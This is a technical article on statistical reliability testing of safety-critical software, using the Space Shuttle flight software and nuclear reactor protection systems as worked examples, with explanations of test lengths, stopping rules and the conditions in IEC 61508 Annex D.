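Two of the three releases failed after the point at which the rule would have stopped testing. If the model were right, each release would have had only about a 1% chance of failing after that point, and two or more would fail in about one in 2,000 sets of three releases. It is much more likely that the failure rate did not keep falling as quickly as the model assumed. Growth models generally have this problem when failures become very rare.

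### A mean instead of an upper bound

Schneidewind's equations predict mean values, so the Shuttle rule compares an average with the threshold and adds no margin for uncertainty. Under the model, the number of remaining failures follows a Poisson distribution. The forecast for OI-A at 52 intervals is a mean of 0.60 remaining failures, which gives a 45% chance of at least one (1 − e^(−0.60)). If the predicted mean is just below one, that chance is 63%.

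The later failures are consistent with this. OI-B, OI-C and OI-D each failed at least once after their fitted curves fell below one remaining failure, and OI-C and OI-D each failed twice.

The risk to a single mission is lower, since a remaining failure may take years to occur. Under the model, after 52 intervals of testing OI-A would have about a 1% chance of failing during an eight-day mission, compared with about 7% after 18 intervals. Even with the 7% risk, it would have met the condition on time by a wide margin. If that were the only condition, any release whose predicted time to next failure was slightly longer than the mission would pass, even though it could have almost a 63% chance of failing in flight.

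An upper bound would have required much more testing. To be 95% sure that OI-A had no failures left, managers would have needed a mean of about 0.05. The fitted curve reaches that level after about 92 intervals, compared with 44 for a mean below one.

Even that calculation treats α and β as exactly known, although the method estimated them from only four failures: two in interval 10, one in interval 14 and one in interval 18. A program that was not improving, with a constant rate of 0.4 failures per interval, fits these data nearly as well, since the fitted decline makes this pattern only about 6% more probable. A constant rate would put no limit on the number of remaining failures, so the data available at interval 18 cannot support a finite 95% upper bound on that number.

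Further testing would help settle the question, because a constant rate would produce about 14 more failures by interval 52, while the fitted curve predicts four. Growth models can provide useful bounds when there are more failures to fit. Musa and Ackerman had 98 when they calculated their upper bound.

### Why every failure counted

The Shuttle programme graded failures from severity 1, with severe implications for the vehicle or crew, to severity 5, which users would not notice. Schneidewind mentions that managers could set a critical value for severity 1 alone, but the analysis counted failures of all severities, partly because this makes the assessment more conservative. The model also needs a minimum number of failures to estimate its parameters, and serious ones were too rare. Of the 47 failures in the four releases, none was severity 1 and 14 were severity 2, which could affect the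 mission's objectives but not safety.

This strictness offsets some of the leniency of using a mean, but it's hard to say how much. Orr cites a 1986 analysis in which about one in 50 errors in the ascent and entry software could have caused the loss of the crew and vehicle. If that share applied to OI-A, the 0.60 remaining failures would include about 0.012 that threatened the crew. The 47 failures are compatible with a lower share, but also with one as high as 6%, which would raise the 0.012 to about 0.04.

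A limit of one failure per release also does not limit failures in the whole program to one, because each mission flew with code from many earlier releases. If the code from each of 20 releases had 0.60 failures left, the whole program would have 12. Software did not cause the loss of Challenger in January 1986, but according to Orr, the main program then still contained more than 300 errors that people would discover over the next 25 years.

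### Adding the buyer's and the developer's risks

Schneidewind and Hinchey (2008), in *Risk-driven software reliability and testing*, later used criteria based on consumer's risk and producer's risk to estimate how many tests, with the associated fault removal, a developer needs before release. They first created test scenarios from hypothetical distributions of faults and failures, then applied them to a release of the Shuttle software. The hypothetical and real results were inconsistent, so they recommended that developers try more than one test criterion.

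This is sensible advice if the developer decides in advance that the software must meet all of the criteria, instead of choosing among them after seeing the results.

### What else went into the launch decision

Schneidewind describes the predictions as one of several tools that managers used, along with inspections, reviews, testing, change control boards and, "perhaps most important", experience and judgement. Managers also considered inspection results and the trend in reported faults when they decided whether to release the software.

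After the contractor delivered a release, NASA normally spent another six to nine months on it before flight. The National Research Council reports that NASA used this time to test the software with flight hardware in realistic scenarios and to train crews. Tests alone were not enough, the council explains, because demonstrating failure probabilities of 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁹ per hour would take far longer than the software's lifetime. The programme therefore also relied on a controlled development process. When someone found a fault, the developers corrected it, identified its cause, changed the step of the process that had missed it and searched the software for similar faults.

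The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) lists the groups that examined the software:

- A software control board evaluated every proposed change and every reported discrepancy, and NASA's safety office had a vote on it.
- The contractor had its own test group, which was separate from its programmers.
- An outside company, Intermetrics, checked the software independently, concentrating on ascent and descent.
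- The astronauts' organisation assessed each change for its effect on flight safety.
- An integration laboratory ran the main and backup software with the Shuttle's hardware.

Before each launch, NASA also held certification test reviews and flight and software readiness reviews.

In August 1984, one of these checks stopped a launch within hours of the planned time. Orr explains that the main program had a one in six chance of sending the "arm" and "fire" commands with the wrong timing to the unit that separated the boosters and fuel tank from the Shuttle. Engineers initially thought the hardware would tolerate this, but a test on the actual unit showed otherwise. NASA delayed the flight by two days while programmers corrected the software and the team checked for related problems. A growth model would have counted this as one failure, the same as a mistake on a display.

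Orr lists 17 severity 1 code errors in software released from 1981 onwards. Running the software in ground tests and simulators exposed ten, and analysing the code without running it exposed the other seven. None caused a failure in flight, although crews flew with six of them in code that was in use.

After the loss of Challenger, NASA and its contractors searched for hidden problems, and five software errors that had already flown were found between March 1986 and April 1988. At least three had been in the software since the first flight. One could leave the control jets without fuel, but only if the Shuttle lost a second engine within a particular 1.5-second period during an emergency. Years of running the software had not exposed this error, partly because simulators rarely ran such emergencies. Programmers found it while reviewing the code for a different change.

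This does not fit well with a model in which the failure rate falls smoothly with execution time, because the number of faults people find also depends on where and how hard they look. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found a similar pattern for the whole vehicle. The estimated risk of losing the Shuttle and its crew barely fell over the first 25 flights, then dropped in steps after major events such as the Challenger and Columbia accidents, when the main causes of risk had become clear.

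NASA eventually estimated the risk of a catastrophic software error directly as part of its risk assessment for the vehicle. For a flight in 2011, it put the chance of such an error during ascent at one in 4,400, compared with one in 90 for losing the vehicle and crew from any cause. Software accounted for about 2% of the total risk and was the sixth-largest contributor.

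## How much testing supports a given upper bound?

The Shuttle programme predicted future failures from past ones, which works only if the software has failed often enough to fit a curve to its failures. Engineers who approve a reactor protection system usually start with software that has no known faults, and they use statistical testing to get evidence that it will rarely fail. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997) defines this as testing with cases drawn at random from the operational profile. The engineers usually plan to run a fixed number of tests and accept the system only if it passes them all.

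### The length of a failure-free test

In the earlier example, 100 demands without a failure gave an upper bound of about 3%. The same reasoning in reverse gives the number of independent tests, n, that a developer needs to support a threshold of p with a confidence of 1 − δ. A system with a pfd of exactly p must have at most a δ chance of passing them all:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms gives the number of tests:

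n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p)

For small p this is nearly ln(1/δ)/p, or about 3/p at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces the underlying bound to a 1934 paper by Clopper and Pearson.

A developer who tolerates F failures needs more tests than one who tolerates none. There must be enough tests that a system whose failure probability equals the threshold has at most a δ chance of failing F times or fewer, which is a sum of binomial probabilities. Tal, McCollin and Bendell tabulate the test lengths for up to ten failures and thresholds down to 10⁻⁴ in *Reliability Demonstration for Safety-Critical Systems*. The table below gives their figures for zero failures and one failure, with a row added for a threshold of 10⁻⁵.

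| Threshold (pfd) | 95%, no failures | 99%, no failures | 95%, one failure | 99%, one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 | 473 | 662 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 | 6,636 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 | 47,437 | 66,381 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 460,515 | 474,385 | 663,833 |

A threshold ten times stricter needs ten times as many tests, but raising the confidence level takes relatively few more. Going from 95% to 99% confidence adds about 54%, and at a pfd of 10⁻³ even 99.9% takes only 6,905 tests. At one test a minute, the failure-free tests in the 99% column would take about eight hours for 10⁻², three days for 10⁻³, a month for 10⁻⁴ and eleven months for 10⁻⁵.

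A digital reactor protection system should be at least as reliable as the analogue one it replaces, which has a pfd of about 10⁻⁵, according to *Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems* (2013), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The report's researchers knew of no study that had demonstrated this level of reliability.

### Hours instead of demands

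For a system that runs continuously, the required failure-free time is

t = ln(1/δ) / λ

where λ is the highest acceptable failure rate. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, calculate that a rate of 10⁻³ per hour at 99% confidence takes 4,605 hours, or a little over six months. The loosest limit for continuous operation in IEC 61508, 10⁻⁵ per hour, would take 53 years on one machine, and the 10⁻⁹ of flight control is far beyond that.

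Testing several copies at once shortens the calendar time, because hours on identical copies add up. Tal and colleagues consider a fighter aircraft that flies one-hour missions. Twelve months of testing around the clock gives 8,760 missions, enough to support an upper bound of about 5 × 10⁻⁴ on the failure probability per mission at 99% confidence. Five copies receiving inputs at twice the normal speed would complete ten times as many missions in the same period. Speeding up the inputs is valid only if the software fails only in response to inputs and faster inputs never make it more reliable. Tal and colleagues suggest checking the first condition with one very long mission and the second with a parallel test at normal speed.

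### Good systems that fail the test

A failure-free test rejects many good systems, as the example with 100 demands showed. The next table gives the chance of passing each of three tests with a threshold of 10⁻³ and a confidence of 99%.

| True pfd | 4,603 tests, no failures | 6,636 tests, at most one | 20,140 tests, at most ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ (at the threshold) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10% | 16% | 57% |
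| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 40% | 62% | 99.7% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 63% | 86% | Nearly 100% |

A system whose pfd is half the threshold has a 90% chance of failing the standard test (the producer's risk). A system needs a pfd of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, ninety times lower than the threshold, to have a 95% chance of passing.

A longer test that tolerates some failures lowers the producer's risk while keeping the consumer's risk at 1%, so it is statistically better. But as Littlewood and Wright explain, a regulator will not license a safety-critical system with a known fault, whatever its estimated pfd. The developer has to repair every fault that the test exposes, so the software that goes into service is slightly different from the software that was tested.

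### Repairing the fault and testing again

The simplest response to a failure is to correct the fault and repeat the whole test. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) write in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* that nuclear engineers would do this. It seems strict, because the developer gets no credit for demands the earlier version handled correctly.

Littlewood and Wright showed that restarting the test after a failure can be too lenient, because it discards the failure along with the earlier successes. If a system fails on its tenth demand, the regulator has reason to suspect poor work or an unusually hard problem, but a restart treats the system as if nobody had tested it. A developer who never fixed anything and kept repeating the test would also eventually pass.

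Their alternative keeps a running account:

1. Before testing starts, calculate the total number of demands needed for zero failures, one failure, two failures and so on.
2. Run the test. If the system reaches the total for zero failures without failing, accept it.
3. If it fails, repair the fault and subtract the demands already run from the total for one failure. The system must handle the remainder without failing.
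4. After each further failure, do the same with the next total.

The test totals below come from Bayesian inference with a uniform prior, which treats every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely before testing. An assessor with real evidence about the software could start from a different prior. After r failures in n demands, the updated belief about the pfd is a beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and n − r + 1. It depends only on these two counts, not on when the failures happened. For 99% confidence in a pfd below 10⁻³, the totals are 4,602 demands with no failures, 6,635 with one, 8,402 with two and 10,041 with three. The classical method requires one more demand in each case.

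If the system fails on demand 1,000, it needs another 5,635 demands without a failure, about 1,000 more than the original test. If it fails again after 2,500 of those, it has used 3,500 demands and needs another 4,902 without a failure. But a system that first fails on the last demand of the original test needs only 2,033 more, because its earlier successes still count.

Littlewood and Wright disliked this second effect, since a failed test then leads to an easier one. They proposed a rule with a different goal, a high probability that the system will handle its next n₀ demands without failing. With a uniform prior and n failure-free demands, that probability is

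(n + 1) / (n + n₀ + 1)

After 4,602 failure-free demands, the probability of no failure is 99% over the next 46 demands and 82% over the next 1,000. If the goal is a 99% probability of no failure over the next 46 demands, a system that has failed once needs 9,229 demands in total, and each further failure adds about 4,626. Littlewood and Wright proved that under this rule each new test is longer than the one before, no matter when the failure happens.

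The table compares the failure-free demands that each approach requires after a first failure.

| First failure on demand | Restart | Rule based on the pfd | Rule based on prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,602 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 4,602 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

The approaches also differ in how much they raise the consumer's risk. If a system has a pfd of exactly 10⁻³ and repairs don't change it, its chance of passing within three attempts is about 3.0% when the developer restarts each time, 2.1% under the pfd rule and 1.05% under the prediction rule. Only the prediction rule stays close to the 1% that the developer promised.

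Littlewood and Wright had a further reason to prefer it. A 99% bound of 10⁻³ doesn't limit how bad the pfd might be in the remaining 1% of cases, so they thought it rash to act as if the pfd were 10⁻³. Under their uniform prior, though, acting that way would be cautious, because a pfd of exactly 10⁻³ gives a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 demands, compared with the 82% above. The warning matters to an assessor who suspects that a system worse than the threshold would be much worse, for example because its designers misunderstood a whole class of emergencies.

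Both rules assume that a repair leaves the pfd unchanged. This is pessimistic if the repair worked, but Littlewood and Wright see no safe way to give credit for it, because nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to the pfd. The assumption is optimistic if the repair introduced a more serious fault, and they had no model for that. The pfd rule is more vulnerable to this second error. After a failure on demand 4,602, it would accept the repaired version after 2,033 failure-free demands, which alone support a bound of only about 2.3 × 10⁻³. Requiring at least a full-length test of every new version avoids this problem, and the prediction rule always requires one.

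Tal and colleagues take the opposite view, treating each repaired version as a new product and discarding earlier results. They consider a developer with a deadline who must choose, after each failure, whether to continue the test or start again with a corrected version. At the 95% confidence they use, if five versions were all exactly at the threshold, there would be a 23% chance that at least one passed a failure-free test.

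### Deciding when to stop

In a failure-free test, the developer can stop at the first failure but can accept the system only after the last planned demand. A poor system usually fails quickly. With a pfd of 10⁻², the first failure comes after about 100 demands on average.

An ordinary confidence bound is valid only for a number of tests chosen in advance, so it is not valid if testers stop when the results look good enough. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) describes using the data to choose the sample size as a well-known form of "p-hacking".

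Tal and colleagues' own proposal shows the effect. They set a limit of 10⁻³ at 95% confidence and accept the system after 2,995 demands with no failures, 4,742 with one or 6,294 with two, whichever comes first. Each criterion alone has a 5% consumer's risk, but the combined risk is higher because a system that misses one criterion can still pass a later one. In a simulation of 100 runs, a system exactly at the limit passed 11 times, and the exact probability is about 9%. Tal and colleagues say that the method satisfies the consumer's risk, but the recommendation to use it for safety-critical systems is hard to accept without a correction.

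They compared it with the sequential test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, in which the developer fixes both risks beforehand. Wald's test keeps a score, which *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) writes out for trials that either succeed or fail:

L = S · ln(p₁/p₀) + (n − S) · ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

Here S is the number of failures in n tests, p₀ is the unacceptable pfd and p₁ is a lower pfd that the developer hopes to have achieved. With p₀ = 10⁻³ and p₁ = 5 × 10⁻⁴, each success adds 0.0005 to the score and each failure subtracts 0.69, so it takes nearly 1,400 successes to offset one failure. If both risks are 5%, the developer accepts the system when the score reaches 2.94, rejects it when the score falls to −2.94, and keeps testing while the score is between the two.

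In the simulation, a system with half the permitted pfd passed Wald's test only 8% of the time, against 47% for the rival method. Much of this gap arose because the simulation stopped both tests after 6,300 demands. Wald's test needs about 5,900 demands to accept a system that has not failed and about 7,300 for one that has failed once, so a single failure ruled out acceptance within the limit. Without the limit, it would accept a system with half the permitted pfd 95% of the time, after about 17,000 demands on average. A fixed-length test with the same two risks needs about 31,400 demands and allows 22 failures. Sequential testing therefore greatly reduces the average number of demands here, but only for a developer willing to release software after failures.

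More recent methods drop the fixed plan. A confidence sequence gives a bound after each test, and all the bounds hold simultaneously with the stated confidence. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) makes no assumption about how the experimenter decides to stop. Ray and Thakkar use this kind of bound instead of one for a fixed number of tests.

Wald's score can serve the same purpose. Suppose the developer sets p₁ to 10⁻⁴ and accepts the system as soon as the observed results are 100 times as probable under p₁ as under p₀. If the true pfd is 10⁻³ or worse, the ratio of these two probabilities starts at 1 and its expected value never rises, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. The developer can check after every demand and keep testing for as long as the budget lasts.

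| Failures so far | Fixed plan at 99% | Test that may stop at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,603 | 5,115 |
| 1 | 6,636 | 7,673 |
| 2 | 8,403 | 10,231 |

The freedom to stop requires 11% more demands than the fixed plan if the system never fails and about 22% more if it fails twice. It lets the developer choose a row after seeing the results, whereas doing so under the fixed plan would invalidate it.

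A test that tolerates no failures can avoid even the 11%. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) proves that any fixed-length test has a sequential version that gives the same verdict at the end. The sequential version tracks the probability that a system at the threshold would go on to pass, given the results so far. For the 4,603-demand test, this probability rises from 1% at the start to 10% halfway through and 100% after the last success, but drops to zero at the first failure. The developer can therefore check the results at any time, but cannot accept the system any sooner.

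### Testing the parts separately

Sometimes nobody can test the whole system at once. Bishop and Povyakalo report that the testers of the protection systems at Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C, a newer British plant, had the hardware for only one component. They derived a bound for this situation:

pfd ≤ ln(1/δ) / N_min

To find N_min, the analyst lists every minimal set of components whose joint failure would make the system fail, adds up the failure-free tests on each set, and takes the lowest total.

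If a system needs both of its components to work, it fails if either one fails, so each needs about 4,600 tests to support a pfd of 10⁻³ with 99% confidence. If the system fails only when both components fail, 2,300 tests on each are enough. Bishop and Povyakalo do not assume that the components fail independently. In the worst case, both fail on exactly the same demands, so a test of either one is as informative as a test of the system. The total is therefore 4,600 tests, the same as for the complete system, with no credit for redundancy.

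### Sizewell B

Sizewell B's target of 10⁻³ was fairly modest because a simple secondary system without software could also shut the reactor down. The testers ran the final version of the protection system through 5,000 simulated demands to support that target at 99% confidence, the level that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) recommends. With no failures, 5,000 demands give an upper bound of about 9.2 × 10⁻⁴.

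The testers generated the demands by first choosing a type of emergency at random, such as a pipe break with loss of coolant, and then choosing details such as the size and position of the break. For convenience, they ran all the demands of one type together. Littlewood and Wright point out that this order is no longer random, so the testers had to complete the full set instead of stopping at the first failure and counting the demands up to that point.

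Accounts differ on why the test was done. Littlewood and Wright, one of whom took part in the discussions, write that the utility volunteered it and that the licence was based on qualitative arguments. Bishop and Povyakalo describe it as part of the independent checks that the regulator required.

### An American test of 10,000 demands

Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017), in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*, carried out a similar trial for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They tested a control system at the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho, which shuts the reactor down if conditions in one of its experimental water loops become dangerous. Their method had four steps:

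1. They took the 200 most frequent combinations of equipment failure from the plant's existing risk assessment. These covered about 99% of the events in which that loop would call for a shutdown.
2. They drew 10,000 samples from the list according to frequency, and varied details such as how fast a valve closed.
3. They simulated the temperature, pressure and flow in the loop for each sample.
4. A computer turned the results into electrical signals, fed them to the control hardware and recorded when it ordered a shutdown.

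The sampling reproduced the expected pattern of demands, which was very uneven. One event, a pump that stops running, accounted for 54% of demands, and the three most frequent events accounted for 86%. An event that accounts for one demand in a thousand would appear in about ten of the tests.

The first run produced 964 early shutdowns, 27 late ones and one case in which the system apparently did not order a shutdown. The researchers repeated that case 100 times, could not reproduce the failure and blamed the test equipment. They then improved the calibration, removed artificial noise from the signals and repeated all 10,000 tests. This time 16 shutdowns were early and 45 were late. After correcting for small inaccuracies in the input and output modules, they found four slightly early shutdowns and no late ones, and recorded zero failures.

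With a uniform prior, this result gives a mean pfd of 10⁻⁴, which was the system's reliability goal and the reason the researchers chose 10,000 tests. But the 95% upper bound is 3 × 10⁻⁴, so the system would not qualify under a rule that compares the upper bound with the threshold. It would need about 30,000 failure-free tests.

The result also depends on which events the researchers counted as failures. If they had counted the unexplained failure in the first run, the upper bound from that run would be about 4.7 × 10⁻⁴. If they had counted the 45 late shutdowns, the mean would be 4.6 × 10⁻³, 46 times the goal. There is a good argument for excluding the late shutdowns, because the researchers allowed the system half a second while its design requirements allowed at least 0.78 seconds. The unexplained failure is harder to dismiss, since a fault that depends on exact timing could also cause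 one failure and then none in 100 repeats.

A separate protection system backs up the plant's control system, and Chu and colleagues found that even a considerably higher probability of failure on demand would barely change the risk of damage to the reactor core. They concluded that fewer tests might have been enough.

### Dungeness B and current British practice

When the operator EDF Energy replaced an obsolete data processing system at the Dungeness B nuclear power station, it aimed for a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻² for the parts of the new system with the most important safety functions. *Application of Statistical Testing to the Data Processing and Control System* (Gough and Kuball, 2014) reports 395 tests without a failure and at least 98% confidence that the target was met. Reaching 99% confidence would have taken 64 more tests without a failure.

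*Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes how EDF now approves software-based devices in its British plants. One part of the case for approval examines how the manufacturer developed the device, mainly against IEC 61508. The other consists of independent checks, which can include statistical testing. EDF uses statistical testing especially when the safety requirement is high or the manufacturer's compliance with the standards has significant gaps.

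One project tested relays that protect the motors of gas circulators, the machines that drive coolant gas through a reactor. EDF showed with high confidence that the pfd was better than 10⁻², at a cost of about £50,000 to £70,000. Specifying the tests took three to six months, and running and analysing them took about six more. According to the table above, supporting a pfd of 10⁻² takes only a few hundred tests, so most of that time probably went on working out what to test and how to judge the results.

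In another project, EDF tested a device that should raise an alarm when the strain in a reactor component changes too quickly. In more than 3,000 tests of about a minute each, the device missed some changes that were barely fast enough to require an alarm. The cause was an undocumented feature that rounded a time setting down to the nearest five seconds. After EDF reconfigured the device, the device passed a new set of tests.

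Littlewood and Wright criticised this kind of restart, but it probably makes little difference here. The device was one of two in a chain that had to achieve an overall pfd of 10⁻². If each device were allowed half of that, 3,000 fresh tests would satisfy Littlewood and Wright's pfd rule at 99% confidence, even after six earlier failures. A developer who plans many more tests than the minimum can still meet the target after some failures.

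EDF's 2017 safety report proposed 50,000 tests, at 99% confidence, on the final software release for Hinkley Point C's protection system, according to the University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*. If the system passes them all, the upper bound will be about 9.2 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the bound for Sizewell B.

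## When is a bound from testing not valid?

A run of 4,603 failure-free tests supports a bound of 10⁻³ only if the tests behave like independent tosses of the same coin. IEC 61508, the standard that defines safety integrity levels (SILs), lists the necessary conditions in Annex D of its Part 7. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, give the five that apply to a system that acts on demand:

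1. The tests have the same distribution as the demands in service.
2. The test runs are statistically independent with respect to the cause of a failure.
3. An adequate mechanism detects any failures that occur.
4. There are more than 100 tests.
5. No test fails.

Anyone can check the last two from the test record. The first three need separate evidence, because software that breaks them can still produce a perfect record.

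### Tests that differ from real use

The bound will be higher than necessary if the tests contain too many of the demands that the software handles badly, and it may be too low if they contain too few. Testers who have seen no failures cannot tell which demands these are, so they have to assume that any mismatch between the tests and actual use makes the bound too low.

Bishop and Povyakalo do this by dividing the demands into classes, such as types of reactor emergency. For a confidence of 1 − δ, the bound is

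ln(1/δ) × the largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of class i in real use and nᵢ is the number of failure-free tests in that class. If the tests match real use, pᵢ/nᵢ is the same for every class and the formula gives the usual bound. Otherwise, it gives the bound for the worst case, in which all the failures belong to the class with the fewest tests relative to its share of real use.

In their example, 3,000 failure-free tests in five classes give a 95% bound of about 10⁻³. Only six of the tests, or 0.2%, belong to the rarest class. If that class made up 10.2% of real demands, the bound would rise to 4 × 10⁻², forty times higher. Software that failed on 39% of these demands would still have a 5% chance of passing all six tests, and 39% of 10.2% is 4%. (The formula gives a slightly higher figure because it is a cautious approximation.)

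A modest number of extra tests can fix this problem. Adding 300 tests of the rare class, 10% more in total, reduces the worst case to 2.3 times the original bound. The worst case stays above the original bound because another class might have become ten percentage points more common instead. With 300 extra tests in each of the five classes, the original bound holds even if any one class is ten percentage points more common than expected.

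A class of demands that nobody tested is a bigger problem, because the software might fail on all of it. The test results alone then cannot support a bound below that class's share of real demands. The American test of 10,000 demands left out about 1% of the events that would call for a shutdown. If the software failed on all of these, they would add about 10⁻² to the probability of failure on demand (pfd), more than 30 times the bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴ from the tests. Failure on all of them is unlikely, because the system receives the same kinds of signals whatever causes the emergency, but the engineers have to justify that judgment from their knowledge of the plant.

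*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes how testers can overlook a class of inputs. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it does not perform its critical function. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the supplier's operating records usually leave the mode out. If the combination occurs occasionally in a customer's plant, the software will fail there, even if all the other inputs match the records exactly.

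Even a program's developers may not know all its inputs. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning (GPS). The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended.

Annex D also describes tests that do not follow real use. In *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2022) quotes a clause whose only prerequisite is that the tests are spread uniformly at random over all possible inputs. Such tests estimate the fraction of possible inputs on which the program fails. This fraction can be much higher or lower than the pfd, because some inputs are far more common in use than others.

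### Tests that succeed together

Tests are independent if the result of one does not affect the chances of the next. They may not be independent if the software keeps data from one run to the next, or if its environment produces similar inputs in succession. If successes tend to occur together, a long run of them is weaker evidence than the same number of successes in independent tests, and a bound calculated by assuming independence is too low.

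Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two quantities: the pfd, p, and the chance λ that a failure is immediately followed by another. If λ equals p, the tests are independent. The chance of passing n tests is

(1 − p) · (1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹

The table uses this formula to calculate the 99% upper bound after 4,603 failure-free tests.

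| Chance that another failure follows a failure | 99% upper bound on the pfd |
|---|---|
| Same as the pfd (independent tests) | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 100% | 99% |

Moderate correlation between tests has a limited effect, since a 50% chance that a failure is followed by another doubles the bound. If that chance is 100%, the first test determines the result of all the others, so 4,603 tests provide no more evidence than one. A system with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ would then pass any number of tests with a probability of 0.9999.

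Testers rarely know how strongly their tests are correlated. Salako and Zhao therefore consider an assessor who thinks the tests are probably independent but isn't sure. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the worst result among all prior beliefs consistent with what the assessor can justify. In one example, the assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated. As failure-free tests accumulate, the assessor's confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴ first rises, much as it would with independent tests, but then falls towards zero.

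A very long run of successes could mean that the software is very reliable, or that the tests are so strongly correlated that they would nearly always succeed together. If the software has any faults, the second explanation eventually becomes more likely. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives an example with 100,000 failure-free tests, in which the assessor had some confidence beforehand that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) was below 10⁻⁵. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound on the pfd is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the assessor has a 0.35% doubt about independence, the bound is 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

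A system with a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁵ has only a 37% chance of passing 100,000 independent tests, while a much worse system has at least a 90% chance of passing them if they are perfectly correlated. Passing every test therefore raises the assessor's doubt from 0.35% to about 1%, which rules out 99% confidence in any low bound.

A small doubt about independence can change the conclusion completely because the method assigns all of that doubt to the most harmful case, perfect correlation. A small correlation would not necessarily have the same effect. Salako and Zhao cite work by Chen and Mills, who found that a modest positive correlation gives bounds comparable to those for independent tests. Negative correlation, in which a failure makes the next one less likely, has almost no effect when no test fails.

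The result is also less drastic if the software may have no faults, since a fault-free program would pass any number of tests too. The assessor's confidence then keeps rising, but only up to a limit. An assessor who was 70% confident beforehand that the program was fault-free cannot reach 99% confidence if the doubt about correlation exceeds about 0.7%.

Running more tests of the same kind does not remove the doubt, so assessors must reduce it in other ways, preferably before testing. Bishop and Povyakalo consider the assumption of independence good enough for reactor protection systems because operators normally reset them after each shutdown, and the software always starts from the same state. Resetting removes correlation caused by stored data, but it does not help if the test generator never produces the difficult demands or the oracle never detects a certain kind of failure.

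### Failures that the oracle misses

If the oracle (the method for judging whether an output is correct) misses a share m of failures at random, each test reveals a failure with probability p(1 − m) instead of p. After 4,603 tests with no recorded failures, the 99% bound on p(1 − m) is 10⁻³, so the bound on p is 10⁻³/(1 − m).

| Share of failures missed | 99% bound after 4,603 tests | Tests needed for a bound of 10⁻³ |
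|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 × 10⁻³ | 4,603 |
| 20% | 1.25 × 10⁻³ | 5,755 |
| 50% | 2 × 10⁻³ | 9,209 |
| 90% | 1 × 10⁻² | 46,050 |

A developer who knew what share of wrong outputs the oracle misses could compensate by running more tests. The developer can estimate this share by giving the oracle outputs known to be wrong. If it rejects 300 of them in a row, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses no more than 1% of such outputs. This bound only covers errors like the ones the developer thought of.

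The failures an oracle misses are unlikely to be random. If the programmers and the people who wrote the oracle relied on the same mistaken requirement, the oracle would accept every failure caused by it, however many tests they ran. Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1994), in *The effect of imperfect error detection on reliability assessment via life testing*, found that testing with an imperfect oracle can still support very low bounds, but not always with the confidence the tester wants. High confidence requires very strong assumptions about the oracle, which they thought unlikely to hold in practice. For example, an assessor who thinks there is a 2% chance that the software often fails in a way the oracle always misses cannot be 99% confident in a low bound.

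An oracle that rejects correct outputs makes the bound too high. For example, the American researchers first counted some acceptable shutdowns as late. Testers are more likely to find this kind of mistake because they investigate apparent failures and have less reason to re-examine apparent successes. The mistakes that remain will therefore tend to make the software look better than it is.

It is unusually easy to tell whether a nuclear protection system has passed a test, because every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown. Most other software has more than one acceptable response, which makes failures harder to recognise, and Ladkin and Littlewood warn that one failure can also hide another.

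### Claims based on past use

Annex D is mainly for existing software with a record of use. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a common case in which a client wants to run a critical function on a real-time operating system and claims that it meets SIL 3, or fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. The client has detailed logs of about 10⁸ hours without a failure of this function. At 99% confidence, the formula requires 4.6 × 10⁷ hours, so the client seems to have about twice the evidence it needs.

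The client must first say what counts as one trial. In the Poisson model, the chance of a failure in the next second is always the same, but an operating system that has just started may be in a very different state from one that has run for months. Ladkin suggests treating everything between start-up and shutdown as a single trial. The input to that trial is the entire sequence of data received in that time, and any such sequence is unlikely to have occurred twice. Ladkin could not see how anyone would show that the sequences in the new application will have the same distribution as the earlier ones, and judged the approach "close to infeasible". But Annex D calls the approach "particularly appropriate" for operating systems.

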